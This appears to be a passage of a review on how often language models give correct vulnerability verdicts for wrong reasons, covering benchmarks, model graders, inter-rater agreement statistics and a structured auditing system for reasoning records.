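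Ullah and colleagues tested codechat-bison, a Google model from the PaLM 2 family, on 48 handwritten programs. With one of the 17 prompts, it answered correctly for 24 programs and gave a reason for 15 of those answers. The reason was correct in 14 cases, so its correct reasoning rate is 93%. A model can raise this rate by giving reasons only when they are obvious. The 14 cases make up only 58% of the model's correct answers and 29% of all 48 programs. A program that always answered "yes" would also have been correct for 24 of the 48.

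One lucky hit involved a handwritten program that replaces certain characters in a text with longer codes. The program accepts at most 31 characters and reserves 129 bytes for the result, assuming that each character becomes at most four. But it replaces an ampersand with five characters, so 26 ampersands are enough to overflow the buffer. In one run, codechat-bison correctly answered that the program could write past the end of its buffer, but attributed the overflow to a missing check of the input's length. The program does check the length, but its 31-character limit is too high.

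Another PaLM 2 model made the opposite error. It correctly described the vulnerability, which was that the program removed semicolons from a command but let other dangerous characters through, and then labeled the program safe. The scheme of Lu and colleagues counts this answer as an ordinary miss and gives no credit for the analysis.

For most answers, the verdict and the reason were either both right or both wrong, but every model sometimes gave a right verdict with a wrong reason and sometimes a wrong verdict with a right reason. The models are obsolete, and most of the programs were far simpler than real projects, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its scores.

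### Short hardware modules

The explanations in RTLReviewBench, the hardware benchmark, were far better. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which a model correctly called a faulty module "buggy". Two models graded each explanation as naming the real defect, claiming a defect that does not exist, or being too vague to identify any defect. A third model settled disagreements. Mahmud calls the first group "grounded", but naming the real defect is a stricter requirement than being true of the code.

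Of the 1,309 explanations, 1,234 (94%) named the real defect. The table lists five of the 12 models to show the range of results. Its last column is again calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Flagged, of 114 buggy | Real defect named | False claim | Vague | Lucky hit rate | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 113 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 97% |
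| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 103 | 9 | 0 | 8% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 12 | 23 | 44% | 45% |

The graders could not agree on a label for the remaining two of Llama's explanations.

Llama 3.3 70B accounts for half of the failures. It flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%, and it wrote all 23 vague explanations. The other 11 models named the real defect in 1,187 of 1,225 cases, or 97%.

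One module shows how verdict scores can favour the wrong model. The specification required the circuit to change only when its clock signal rises, but the module also reacted to a reset signal at other times. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 called the module buggy without mentioning the reset. They objected instead to the way it sets one of its outputs, which SystemVerilog allows. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the output but also overlooked the reset and called the module correct, its only miss in the 114 modules. Verdict scores put the two GPT models ahead of Gemini on this module, even though all three missed the bug and only the GPT models made a false claim about the output.

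Mahmud concludes that for weaker reviewers, a correct verdict is often a by-product of rejecting everything. The counts support this only in part. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules, more than any other model, yet it named the real defect in 92% of the buggy modules it flagged. A model can therefore over-flag without reaching many correct verdicts for the wrong reason, at least when the real defect is easy to find. Over-flagging lowers GPT-4.1's reasoning F1 mainly through false alarms.

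### Near-perfect marks in a test without safe code

The most favourable figures for vulnerabilities come from Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They tested whether four inexpensive models detect vulnerabilities better when they also see the functions that call the one under review, or the functions it calls. They took the code from ReposVul, one of the three datasets that Lu and colleagues merged.

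Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a program that always printed "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. When the models saw only the function itself, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 99%, Claude Haiku 4.5 98%, GPT-5 Mini 91% and GPT-4.1 Mini 76%. On the 237 functions where the comparison was possible, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 74% without the called functions and 54% with them. Lira and colleagues treat this as a loss of performance. But the test included no corrected functions, so one can't tell whether the model had become worse at recognising vulnerabilities or less inclined to flag code in general.

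One person then graded 986 explanations, all written when the model saw only the function. An explanation got the top mark for correctness, 2, if it gave the right type of vulnerability, the right location and the right root cause. A second mark covered completeness, which included describing a possible attack or a repair. Of the 986 explanations, 928 (94%) got the top mark for correctness. Claude Haiku 4.5 got both top marks in 235 of 251 cases, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the model correctly identified and explained the vulnerability in 93.6% of the cases evaluated.

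It is unclear which answers this sample contains. Lira and colleagues write that they evaluated explanations of "detected vulnerabilities", but they sampled functions and graded what each model had written about them. In Python, some of these answers were not detections. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only 56 of 77 functions, but the grader graded 63 of its explanations, so at least 7 must have come from answers that called the vulnerable function safe. A random sample of 63 would have contained about 17 such answers.

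Yet 56 of the 63 explanations got the top mark for correctness. An explanation of why a vulnerable function is safe names no vulnerability, so it should not normally get that mark. Either the sample happened to include every Python function that GPT-4.1 Mini flagged, and all 56 explanations were right, or the grader gave top marks to some explanations of wrong verdicts. The second seems more likely, because a random sample across all three languages would have contained about 61 "safe" answers from this model, but only 22 of its 251 explanations got less than the top mark.

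This problem hardly affects Claude Haiku 4.5, which called only 11 of 451 functions safe. But Haiku was never asked about the corrected versions, so its score doesn't show whether it would have described the same vulnerabilities in those too. The score also depends on a single grader, working from the CVE's category, the affected lines and a description of the patch instead of a written diagnosis.

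### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the spread comes from how the figures are calculated. Lu and colleagues' 30.3% is a share of all correct verdicts, pooled over ten models of very different strength. Sun and Meng's 26% to 55% is a share of correct "vulnerable" verdicts, calculated separately for each model and setting. The two sets of results largely overlap when expressed as reasoning F1.

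The hardware results are still far above both after the same conversion. The specifications and the short modules, about 29 lines on average, probably help models with explanations as they do with verdicts. In a loose comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 had a lucky hit rate of 5% on hardware modules, while the slightly older GPT-5.2 had 26% to 32% on vulnerable Python functions.

A better comparison keeps the models and the scoring the same. The earlier version of the paper by Lu and colleagues also has results for the small programs of the Juliet Test Suite. With the plain prompt, these are the reasoning F1 scores on both kinds of code:

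| Model | Small programs with planted faults | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | under 50% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | under 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | under 50% |

When the prompt named the category, scores on the small programs rose to between 87% and 96%. The Juliet programs may have been in the models' training data, which would exaggerate the difference. But a similar difference appeared in a separate experiment by Lu and colleagues, which used 114 samples from SVEN, another set of real vulnerabilities. These samples have less surrounding code and more common kinds of fault. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached a reasoning F1 of 54% on them, higher than any of the much larger models scored on the main test set.

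The type of vulnerability probably also matters. With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged about 70% of pairs correctly when the fault let an attacker insert scripts or other code. In those cases, a reader can follow the attacker's input through the program. For missing or faulty access control, none of the three models got more than 20% right. Sun and Meng suggest that these faults are harder because the model has to notice that something is missing. The scores cover only verdicts, and some of the groups contain only a few pairs.

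Models also differ on identical code. In Mahmud's audit, the same graders judged every model on the same modules, and lucky hit rates ranged from 0% to 44%. In Sun and Meng's function-only test, the rates ranged from 26% to 46%. The 26% is GPT-5.2's rate and is based on only 42 detections, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 41%. This makes the ranking of the three models less certain than it looks.

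Finally, the researchers set different standards for a match, quite apart from any errors the graders made in applying them:

| Study | What an explanation needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Sun and Meng | Agreement with the documented vulnerability, judged on its type, the code involved, the root cause and the method of attack |
| Lu and colleagues | A root cause that agrees with the reference in meaning |
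| Mahmud | Full or partial identification of the real defect |
| Lira and colleagues | For the top mark in correctness: the right type, location and root cause, in the opinion of one person |
| Ullah and colleagues | Two of three similarity tests |

An explanation that named the right variable but was vague about how an attacker could exploit it would probably satisfy Mahmud's graders and might fail with Sun and Meng. None of these standards requires every step of the reasoning to be sound.

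How strict a rubric is on paper doesn't predict its scores very well, however. The rubric of Lira and colleagues is nearly as strict as the criteria of Sun and Meng, yet 94% of explanations got top marks under it. Easier code probably isn't the reason, because Lu and colleagues drew partly on the same dataset and got much lower scores. Newer models and lenient grading may each account for some of the gap. The simplest way to separate the two would be to have several teams grade the same explanations, each by its own rules.

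## How far the graders of explanations can be trusted

Every rate in the previous section depends on a grader that decides whether an explanation names the true cause. The grader can be a person who follows a written rubric, a program that measures how closely an explanation resembles a reference text, or a language model that scores another model's explanation (a model grader). Researchers mostly use model graders because there is so much to grade: Lu and colleagues, for example, had 4,560 answers. A model grader can come close to an expert's judgement, but how close depends heavily on what it receives along with the explanation.

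### How well people agree with each other

Researchers usually test the other graders against experts, so it matters whether experts agree. Lira and colleagues used a single grader, so agreement can't be measured in their study. When two people grade the same explanations, the simplest measure of agreement is the share they label the same way. This share can be high just because one label is common. If two graders each accept 90% of explanations at random, they agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

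Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement, in the same way as the earlier correction for common category labels. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Wang (2026) each labelled the same 120 explanations. They agreed in 110 cases (91.7%) on whether an explanation referred to details of its input or stayed general, but kappa was only 0.54. They agreed in 116 cases (96.7%) on whether it compared the answer with an alternative, and kappa was 0.93. Most explanations referred to details, so chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement on the first question, compared with about 52% on the second.

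How well experts agree also depends on the question. In *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024), two co-authors graded explanations of 421 vulnerable functions. Their kappa was 0.75 to 0.92 on whether the explanation correctly identified the vulnerability, and 0.60 to 0.65 on whether it gave usable advice on a repair. Finer scales make agreement harder still. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how well an explanation followed from the true description of a cyberattack. Their kappa was only 0.41, even with a version of the measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

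### Similarity to a reference text

A program can compare an explanation with a reference text by counting shared words. It can also convert both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how closely the two lists align. Ullah and colleagues used both methods and a judgement from GPT-4 in their 2023 framework.

Word overlap can fail badly when two explanations differ only in the crucial words. Suppose the reference explanation for the memcached fault is "the strncpy call can read past the end of its source". The wrong explanation "the sprintf call can write past the end of its buffer" shares 8 of its 11 words with the reference, while the correct explanation "copying a path shorter than addr_text may run into memory beyond it" shares none.

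Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but their scores are hard to turn into a decision. Andersson and Wang compared explanations of the same Python code by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average similarity for each pair of models was between 0.87 and 0.92, where 1 means identical. No fixed value separates high similarity from low, so anyone grading with such scores would have to find a threshold within a narrow range, and the right threshold could change with the task.

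Model graders seem far better than similarity scores in one comparison. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations* (Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky, 2026) tested both on students' explanations of single lines of code. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 98%, compared with 72% for the best similarity method.

However, their detailed results show that the two methods were tested on different sets of explanations. The similarity methods classified 1,794 correct explanations and the same number of incorrect ones written by another language model. GPT-3.5 graded the same 1,794 correct explanations but only 60 incorrect ones, all written by students. It identified 14 of the 60 as incorrect. A program that labeled every explanation correct would have reached the same F1 of 98%.

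Balanced accuracy, here the average of the first two columns, gives a different picture:

| Method | Correct explanations accepted | Incorrect explanations rejected | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best similarity method | 90% | 39% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, asked what the line does | 99% | 23% | 61% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5, asked what the line contributes to the program | 81% | 52% | 66% | 89% |

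Of the two GPT-3.5 prompts, the one with the lower F1 was better at catching mistakes. The figures show that a grader can reach an F1 of 98% and still miss most wrong explanations. The incorrect explanations came from different sources, so we can't tell from these figures whether similarity or model grading works better.

### What a model grader sees and returns

Sun and Meng gave their grader, GPT-4.1, the tested model's final answer and the records of the vulnerability and its fix. GPT-4.1 returned a structured record with a judgement, accurate or inaccurate, and a written critique that lets a researcher see why an explanation failed. Sun and Meng noticed from these critiques that models often blamed "insufficient input validation" regardless of the actual fault.

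Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the grader. It only compared the stated root cause with the reference cause and returned "match" or "mismatch". An explanation could match even if it used different wording or reached the same cause by a different route. It was a mismatch if it named the wrong variable, function, path or check, left out an essential causal link, or was too generic.

A model may favour explanations that resemble its own, so both teams chose a grader that was not among the models they tested. But Sun and Meng's grader, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as GPT-5.2, which had the lowest lucky hit rates in their experiment. Their check of the grader covered 50 cases across six combinations of model and method, about eight for each, which is too few to detect a moderate bias towards one model. The other team's grader, GPT-5, drafted the reference causes that it later used for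 grading, although people verified those in the test set.

Some researchers let a model grade its own output. In Jin and Chen's study of code review, GPT-4o checked its own and the other models' explanations for contradictions. Mao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to grade its own explanations and those of a smaller model they had trained. On PrimeVul functions, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 94.6% of its own explanations as accurate, while human graders accepted 93.0%. For the smaller model's explanations, the figures were 46.5% and 43.8%. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly more lenient than the human graders on both sets, but it was no more lenient towards its own explanations than towards the smaller model's.

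### Checking model graders against people

Lu and colleagues checked their grader on 400 answers, 200 that GPT-5 had labelled "match" and 200 that it had labelled "mismatch". Two people first labelled 40 of them together to agree on guidelines, then labelled the other 360 independently, reaching a kappa of 0.85. They settled their differences by discussion, and a third person decided the hardest cases. The final human labels differed from GPT-5's on 18 of the 200 mismatches (9%) and 3 of the 200 matches (1.5%).

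GPT-5 was less reliable at the finer task of sorting wrong explanations into 12 types of error, where its average kappa with the human labels was 0.72.

Sun and Meng had two security researchers grade 50 explanations using the same evidence as GPT-4.1. These are the results:

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and first expert | 96% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 and second expert | 94% | 0.88 |
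| First and second expert | 92% | 0.84 |

So the model agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. The percentages contain a small error. They correspond to 2, 3 and 4 disagreements in 50 cases, or 9 in total, but the total should be even, because with only two possible labels, any case that splits the three graders produces exactly two disagreements between pairs. One of the figures may be off by a single case, which hardly affects the conclusion. The small sample matters more, because with 2 disagreements in 50, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

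A third check gave a similar result. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, a model grader that had the CVE description, commit message and patch agreed with experts on 48 of 50 findings. In the other two cases, it rejected a finding that did describe the documented vulnerability. The researchers also checked every match the grader accepted and found one mistake.

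### Correcting a published rate for grader errors

Error rates like those of Lu and colleagues make it possible to correct a published result. Suppose that a grader labels the explanations of 1,000 correct verdicts and calls 300 of them mismatches, a rate of 30%. If 9% of the mismatch labels are wrong, 27 of the 300 explanations were in fact right. If 1.5% of the match labels are wrong, about 10 of the other 700 explanations were in fact wrong. The corrected rate is

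0.30 × (1 − 0.09) + 0.70 × 0.015 = 0.2835, or about 28.4%.

The same calculation lowers the mismatch rate reported by Lu and colleagues from 30.3% (725 mismatches among 2,394 correct verdicts) to 28.6%.

The formula depends on what the 9% measures, which here is the share of mismatch labels that people overturned. If it were instead the share of right explanations that the grader rejected, and the 1.5% were the share of wrong ones that it accepted, an observed rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of 23.5%.

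The correction also assumes that the error rates, which Lu and colleagues measured on a sample of all answers, hold for answers with correct verdicts. This is fairly safe for the match labels, because 1,669 of the 1,714 matches had correct verdicts. It is less safe for the mismatch labels, because only 725 of the 2,846 mismatches did. Many of the other mismatches are probably easy to grade, such as those where a model called a vulnerable function safe and so named no cause.

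About 51 of the 200 mismatches that people checked would have come with correct verdicts. If all 18 errors were among those 51, more than a third of those labels would be wrong, and an observed mismatch rate of 30% would fall to about 20%. If none were, the rate would rise to about 31%. The published counts can't narrow this range, but Lu and colleagues could by reporting the errors for correct verdicts separately.

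Sun and Meng don't report whether GPT-4.1's disagreements with the experts were wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances, so we can't correct their lucky hit rates in the same way. In the other two checks, most errors were wrongful rejections. If the same is true of GPT-4.1, the published lucky hit rates are slightly too high.

### Graders without a reference

Many graders are not given the true cause to check explanations against. Mao and colleagues describe giving DeepSeek-V3 the grading task and its criteria, but do not mention giving it a fix. On accuracy, its agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.52 to 0.65, well below the 0.75 to 0.92 between the two humans. For the smaller model's explanations, these figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 and the human graders gave the same label only about 80% to 83% of the time.

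For functions from the DiverseVul dataset, the kappas for clarity and repair advice were both close to zero, but for different reasons. People accepted nearly all the explanations as clear, and when almost every rating is the same, kappa can be low despite high agreement. For DeepSeek-V3's own explanations, kappa for clarity was 0.01 although the grader and the people must have agreed in about 97% of cases. On repair advice, they did disagree. People found usable advice in 83% of the smaller model's explanations, while DeepSeek-V3 found it in 61%, and the two agreed in only about 58% of cases.

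Andersson and Wang also compared a model grader with people, asking both which of two explanations was better. On code, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the majority of ten survey participants in 19 of 36 comparisons. Claude and the majority agreed on correctness for five of the six pairs of explanations but never on clarity, because Claude rated every pair as equally clear.

In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of graders without a reference. They built CodeRQ-Bench from 732 pieces of reasoning by language models: 341 about writing code, 139 about summarising it and 252 about whether it contains a bug. The code-writing examples and their expert labels come from an earlier study. For the other two tasks, three experts labelled each piece of reasoning as correct or incorrect. Their agreement before discussion was almost perfect, with a Fleiss'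 kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.91 for summaries and 0.95 for bug detection.

For bug detection, the experts judged reasoning correct only if it identified the right cause, acknowledged every bug that affects the program's behaviour, described the order of execution correctly, reached one clear verdict and did not contradict itself. By this standard, 99 of the 252 pieces of reasoning were incorrect.

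Li, Chen and colleagues first tried three evaluators developed for general reasoning, such as arithmetic. ReCEval breaks reasoning into premises and conclusions and tests whether each conclusion follows. SocREval has a language model write its own answer before scoring the reasoning. CaSE scores whether each step is relevant and fits the steps before it.

These evaluators made 1,069 misjudgements. They gave high scores to incorrect reasoning in 709 cases (missed errors) and low scores to correct reasoning in 360 (false alarms). If each of the three scored all 732 pieces, they gave high scores to 63% of the incorrect reasoning and 66% of the correct reasoning, so their scores were almost no help in telling the two apart.

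GPT-5.2 sorted the misjudgements by cause, and people considered 61 of 65 sampled diagnoses valid. A case could have more than one cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| No outside evidence | The evaluator accepts a plausible claim, for example about a library, without looking it up | Missed errors (85%) |
| Overlooked ambiguity | It accepts confident reasoning about a task whose description is incomplete | Missed errors (77%) |
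| Poor combination of scores | One misjudged step outweighs many good ones, or good steps dilute a fatal error | False alarms (75%) |
| Self-written reference | Its own answer contains the same mistake as the reasoning | Missed errors (97%) |
| Misread code | It treats statements about code as ordinary prose | False alarms (91%) |

In one case of missing evidence, a model had to write a function that resets a Python program's logging. Its reasoning included a call to logging.shutdown(), which, according to Python's documentation, is meant for when a program exits. CaSE gave the reasoning full marks and SocREval gave it 4 out of 5. In a case of poorly combined scores, a model correctly explained why a short program had no bugs. CaSE approved 16 of the 18 "steps" but gave zero to the other two, which were section headings, and those zeros reduced the whole explanation to the lowest mark.

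### A two-stage evaluator

Li, Chen and colleagues then built their own evaluator, VERA, which runs on GPT-4o-mini. Hu and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated system that audits explanations. In the first stage, the model can search the web to check technical claims before it rates the reasoning from 1 to 10. The evaluator converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1.

In the second stage, the model rates how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity (h), both from 0 to 1. If a is at least 0.4 and h is below 0.5, the evaluator subtracts a × (1 − 2h) from the score.

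One task, for example, asked for a function that sets some options of the programming language R but didn't specify which, and the tested model invented some. The first stage gave its reasoning 6 out of 10, which rescales to 0.556. With a = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the penalty should be 0.3 and the final score 0.256. The paper reports 0.466, which doesn't fit its formula, though both scores are below the midpoint, so the reasoning counts as incorrect either way.

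The table shows how likely each evaluator is to score a randomly chosen piece of correct reasoning above an incorrect one, a measure known as AUROC. Random scores would give 0.50.

| Task | Best existing evaluator | Li, Chen and colleagues | The same without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Resolving reported issues in real projects | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
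| Summarising code | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Detecting bugs | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 0.26 is the new evaluator's lead over the weakest rival on bug detection. Its lead over the best rival on each task is between 0.04 and 0.12. That lead is smallest for bug detection, where the new evaluator still ranks incorrect reasoning above correct reasoning more than a quarter of the time. Most of the improvement comes from the web search. Without it, the evaluator does no better than chance on issues in real projects.

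The results for writing functions may also be of little use for studying right answers with wrong reasons. For all seven evaluators that Li, Chen and colleagues compared, the scores predict whether the final code is correct exactly as well as they predict whether the reasoning is correct. Either the two sets of labels are identical, which would mean that the dataset contains no correct code with wrong reasoning, or the paper reports the same figures twice.

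### Why having the fix makes such a difference

The results form a fairly clear pattern:

| Study | What the grader has besides the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Meng | CVE description, commit message, diff, CWE labels | 94% to 96% agreement with experts |
| Lu and colleagues | Written reference cause | People confirmed 91% of mismatches and 98.5% of matches |
| Mao and colleagues | Grading criteria, no fix mentioned | About 80% to 83% agreement on accuracy for the smaller model's explanations |
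| Li, Chen and colleagues, existing evaluators | The task and the final answer | AUROC of 0.46 to 0.68 on bug detection |

A grader that has the fix only needs to compare the explanation with it. Without the fix, it first has to find the fault itself, and it may make the same mistake as the tested model. In the memcached example, a grader that also treated strncpy as the safer call would probably accept Claude's explanation. If it had the diff, it would see that the developers changed the strncpy line and left sprintf alone.

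This also helps to explain which way graders err. Graders with a reference err mostly by rejecting explanations that people accept, perhaps because the wording differs too much from the reference. Without a reference, the more common error is to accept explanations that people reject, since a fluent account of a fault that doesn't exist looks much like an account of a real one. A lucky hit rate measured without a reference is therefore likely to be too low.

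The comparison between studies is not entirely fair. The graders without a reference were often older or cheaper models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and a current model might find more of the faults itself. Li, Chen and colleagues' experts also applied a stricter standard, under which a single false step could make the reasoning incorrect. A fairer test would have one model grade the same explanations with and without the fix. Li, Chen and colleagues' comparison with and without web search comes closest to this, and access to evidence helped on every task.

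Giving a grader a reference also doesn't guarantee that it will agree closely with people. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, the grader had the true description of each attack, yet its kappa with the consensus of the human raters was only 0.58. The kappa between the people was lower, at 0.41, so the five-point scale was probably part of the problem. Similarly, in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), model graders agreed well with 12 people on whether explanations of program failures gave a cause and suggested an action. They agreed less on whether the explanations were brief enough, and the people were never unanimous about that.

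The experts in Sun and Meng's check worked from the same records as GPT-4.1, and gaps in those records could have misled both. So 96% agreement doesn't mean that 96% of the grader's labels are true.

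## Checking each step of an explanation against the code

A grader without the fix has to find the fault before it can judge whether an explanation names it. Hu and colleagues instead check whether each step of the explanation is true of the code, which is easier and needs no reference cause. A program can do part of this checking, for example by testing whether the code frees a piece of memory at the point given in the explanation.

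A program can't reliably pick such claims out of free prose, so Hu and colleagues have the model fill in a form they call a Structured Reasoning Record. An auditing system, VERA, then runs eight checks on the form.

### A fault as a sequence of states

The form represents a vulnerability as a forbidden sequence of states. A program allocates memory, uses it and then frees it. Accessing the memory in the freed state is a use-after-free, freeing it again in that state is a double free, and never freeing it is a leak. Hu and colleagues cover these three faults, the use of NULL pointers, and the failure to release other resources such as open files.

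A model that reports a use-after-free should therefore be able to name the operation that frees the memory, a later operation that accesses it, and a path through the program on which both happen. The record has four blocks for this information:

1. The scope lists the relevant variables, their initial states, the operations on them, and any aliases, which are different pointers to the same memory.
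2. The trace lists the paths and, step by step, which operation runs on which path and how it changes the state.
3. The findings give a result for each CWE category.
4. The conclusion gives the verdict and the category that justifies it.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar form for a different question, whether two patches have the same effect on a project's tests. Its "certificate" has fields for premises, an execution trace for each test, and a conclusion. But these fields contain free text, which is harder for a program to check.

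The cache program from the first section shows what the record adds. An outdated comment had led a model to believe that cache_remove frees the entry. A model grader that read the explanation as free text accepted it, misled by the same comment. This is the explanation as a record:

| Block | What the model entered | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A pointer e, initially allocated, and three operations: cache_lookup, cache_remove and an access to e->refs | Two later lines free memory, and another then reads the freed entry |
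| Trace | cache_remove frees e, and the next step accesses e->refs | cache_remove only deletes a key from an index, so the access to e->refs is safe |
| Findings | Use-after-free identified | The category is correct |
| Conclusion | Vulnerable | The verdict is correct |

### Eight errors and eight checks

Each check looks for one kind of error:

| Check | Error | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The record omits a relevant variable or operation, invents one, or gives a wrong initial state | Program |
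| 2. Assumptions | A claim rests on something outside the code, such as a guess from a function's name | Language model |
| 3. Paths | A step refers to a path that the record never declared | Program |
| 4. Dead code | A step relies on code that can never run | Program |
| 5. Gaps | The trace follows a variable but skips one of the operations on it | Program |
| 6. State changes | An operation does not have the stated effect, or the steps are in the wrong order | Program |
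| 7. Aliases | The record misses an alias or does not update its state | Language model |
| 8. Consistency | The trace, findings and verdict do not fit together | Mostly program |

In the cache example, check 1 flags the missing operations. Check 2 should flag the assumption about cache_remove, and check 6 flags the change from allocated to freed, because nothing in the code shows that cache_remove frees anything. Check 8 flags nothing, since the stated conclusion does follow from the false steps.

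The programs read the source text without compiling it, so they are easy to run but can establish less. Hu and colleagues define the third kind of error as claiming a path that does not exist in the code, but the check only compares path labels within the record. A model could therefore invent a branch, declare it properly and pass.

Check 6 may also reject true statements. Suppose a project has its own function for freeing memory, and the code given to the model calls that function but does not include its body. A model that correctly infers what the function does has no more evidence than the model had about cache_remove. Some of the checks only give a warning when code is missing, but Hu and colleagues do not explain how check 6 would distinguish this case from the cache_remove case.

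### Planting errors to test the auditor

Measuring how many errors the auditor catches requires records with known errors. Hu and colleagues borrowed a method from software testing, where developers plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. They altered records written by Sonnet-5 in 13 ways, such as deleting a variable, reversing two steps or flipping the verdict. This produced 2,768 faulty records without manual labelling.

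They then counted how often the intended check caught the planted error. For comparison, they had language models alone perform all eight checks on the same records. The ranges below cover the five kinds of fault.

| Check | Auditor | GPT-4.1 alone | Mistral Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | 53–68% | 53–75% | 98–100% |
| 2. Assumptions | 20–47% (using GPT-4.1) | 25–47% | 90–100% |
| 3. Paths | 100% | 68–75% | 99–100% |
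| 4. Dead code | 44–91% | 20–35% | 100% |
| 5. Gaps | 59–71% | 10–44% | 94–100% |
| 6. State changes | 100% | 0–50% | 100% |
| 7. Aliases | 17–33% (using GPT-4.1) | 0–33% | 50–100% |
| 8. Consistency | 100% | 86–100% | 89–100% |

Checks 3, 6 and 8 caught every planted error, but this mainly shows that the program works as intended. One of the planted path errors is a reference to an undeclared path, which is what check 3 is designed to detect.

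Hu and colleagues address this concern by comparing the planted errors with natural ones. Three language models searched 3,000 unaltered records for errors of any kind, and nearly everything they reported fit one of the eight types. However, about 91% of the path errors they reported were vague conditions for taking a path, which Check 3, as described, does not test for. Only about 9% were undeclared paths.

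The auditor also does not always beat a language model. Hu and colleagues write that Mistral catches so many errors only because it flags too much. That is true of checks 3, 4 and 8, where it also flagged 9% to 26% of the records whose planted error belonged to another check. On checks 1, 5 and 6, its false alarm rate was at most 2%, so it was clearly better than the auditor at finding scope errors and gaps in the trace. Hu and colleagues write that the auditor caught 91.5% of the gaps, but their results table shows 59% to 71%.

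How often the auditor catches unsupported assumptions depends almost entirely on which model runs check 2. With GPT-4.1 it caught 20% to 47%, with DeepSeek-V3 41% to 55%, and with Mistral 90% to 100%, at a false alarm rate of no more than 12%. The models also differed on natural errors. In the same 3,000 records, GPT-4.1 flagged 421 unsupported claims and DeepSeek-V3 flagged 2,972. The results for alias errors are even less certain, because the published fractions suggest that Hu and colleagues could plant only a few for each kind of fault.

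A test outside software found a similar divide between mechanical errors and errors of meaning. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 120 errors in correct solutions to engineering problems. Half changed one digit, and the other half misstated a rule or formula but left every digit unchanged. The deterministic checks flagged none of the misstated rules or formulas, and four model graders each labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

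### Error rates for right and wrong verdicts

Hu and colleagues then ran the auditor on records from six models, covering about 850 pairs of vulnerable and corrected C and C++ functions. They left out checks 2 and 7 because these were unreliable. Five of the models produced a readable record at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model, did so only 75% of the time.

| Check | Fails when the verdict is correct | Fails when the verdict is incorrect |
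|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | 51% | 48% |
| 3. Paths | 23% | 22% |
| 4. Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| 5. Gaps | 31% | 31% |
| 6. State changes | 39% | 39% |
| 8. Consistency | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons and that the quality of their reasoning is unrelated to the accuracy of their verdicts. The near-equal rates would also appear if the verdicts were little better than chance. Suppose a model writes the same flawed record for both versions of a function and calls both vulnerable. Only one verdict is correct, so the same errors count once toward the rate for correct verdicts and once toward the rate for incorrect ones.

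The verdicts seem to have been close to chance, as in the smaller manual audit of use-after-free pairs. For unreleased resources in the larger test, the models flagged 75% of the faulty functions and 73% of the safe ones. A better test of whether sound reasoning leads to correct verdicts would use a task where models can tell faulty and safe versions apart, such as the hardware reviews.

The same errors often appeared in both members of a pair. According to the paper's text, both versions failed the scope check in 51% of pairs, the state-change check in 28% and the consistency check in 57%. The figures in the table are somewhat lower, at 44%, 23% and 50%. If errors in the two versions were independent, the expected rates would be only about 25%, 15% and 38%. In 32% of pairs, the two records had the same result on every check.

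Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models match familiar patterns in the code to reach a verdict, then generate a made-up trace to justify it. They also point to 103 safe functions that all six models classified as vulnerable, compared with 37 vulnerable ones that all six classified as safe. The auditor found an error in 98% of the records for those 103 functions. But it finds errors in most records, and two nearly identical functions would produce similar records even if the errors were harmless omissions, so the repeated errors are consistent with pattern matching but don't prove it.

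### Faults in the reasoning or in the form

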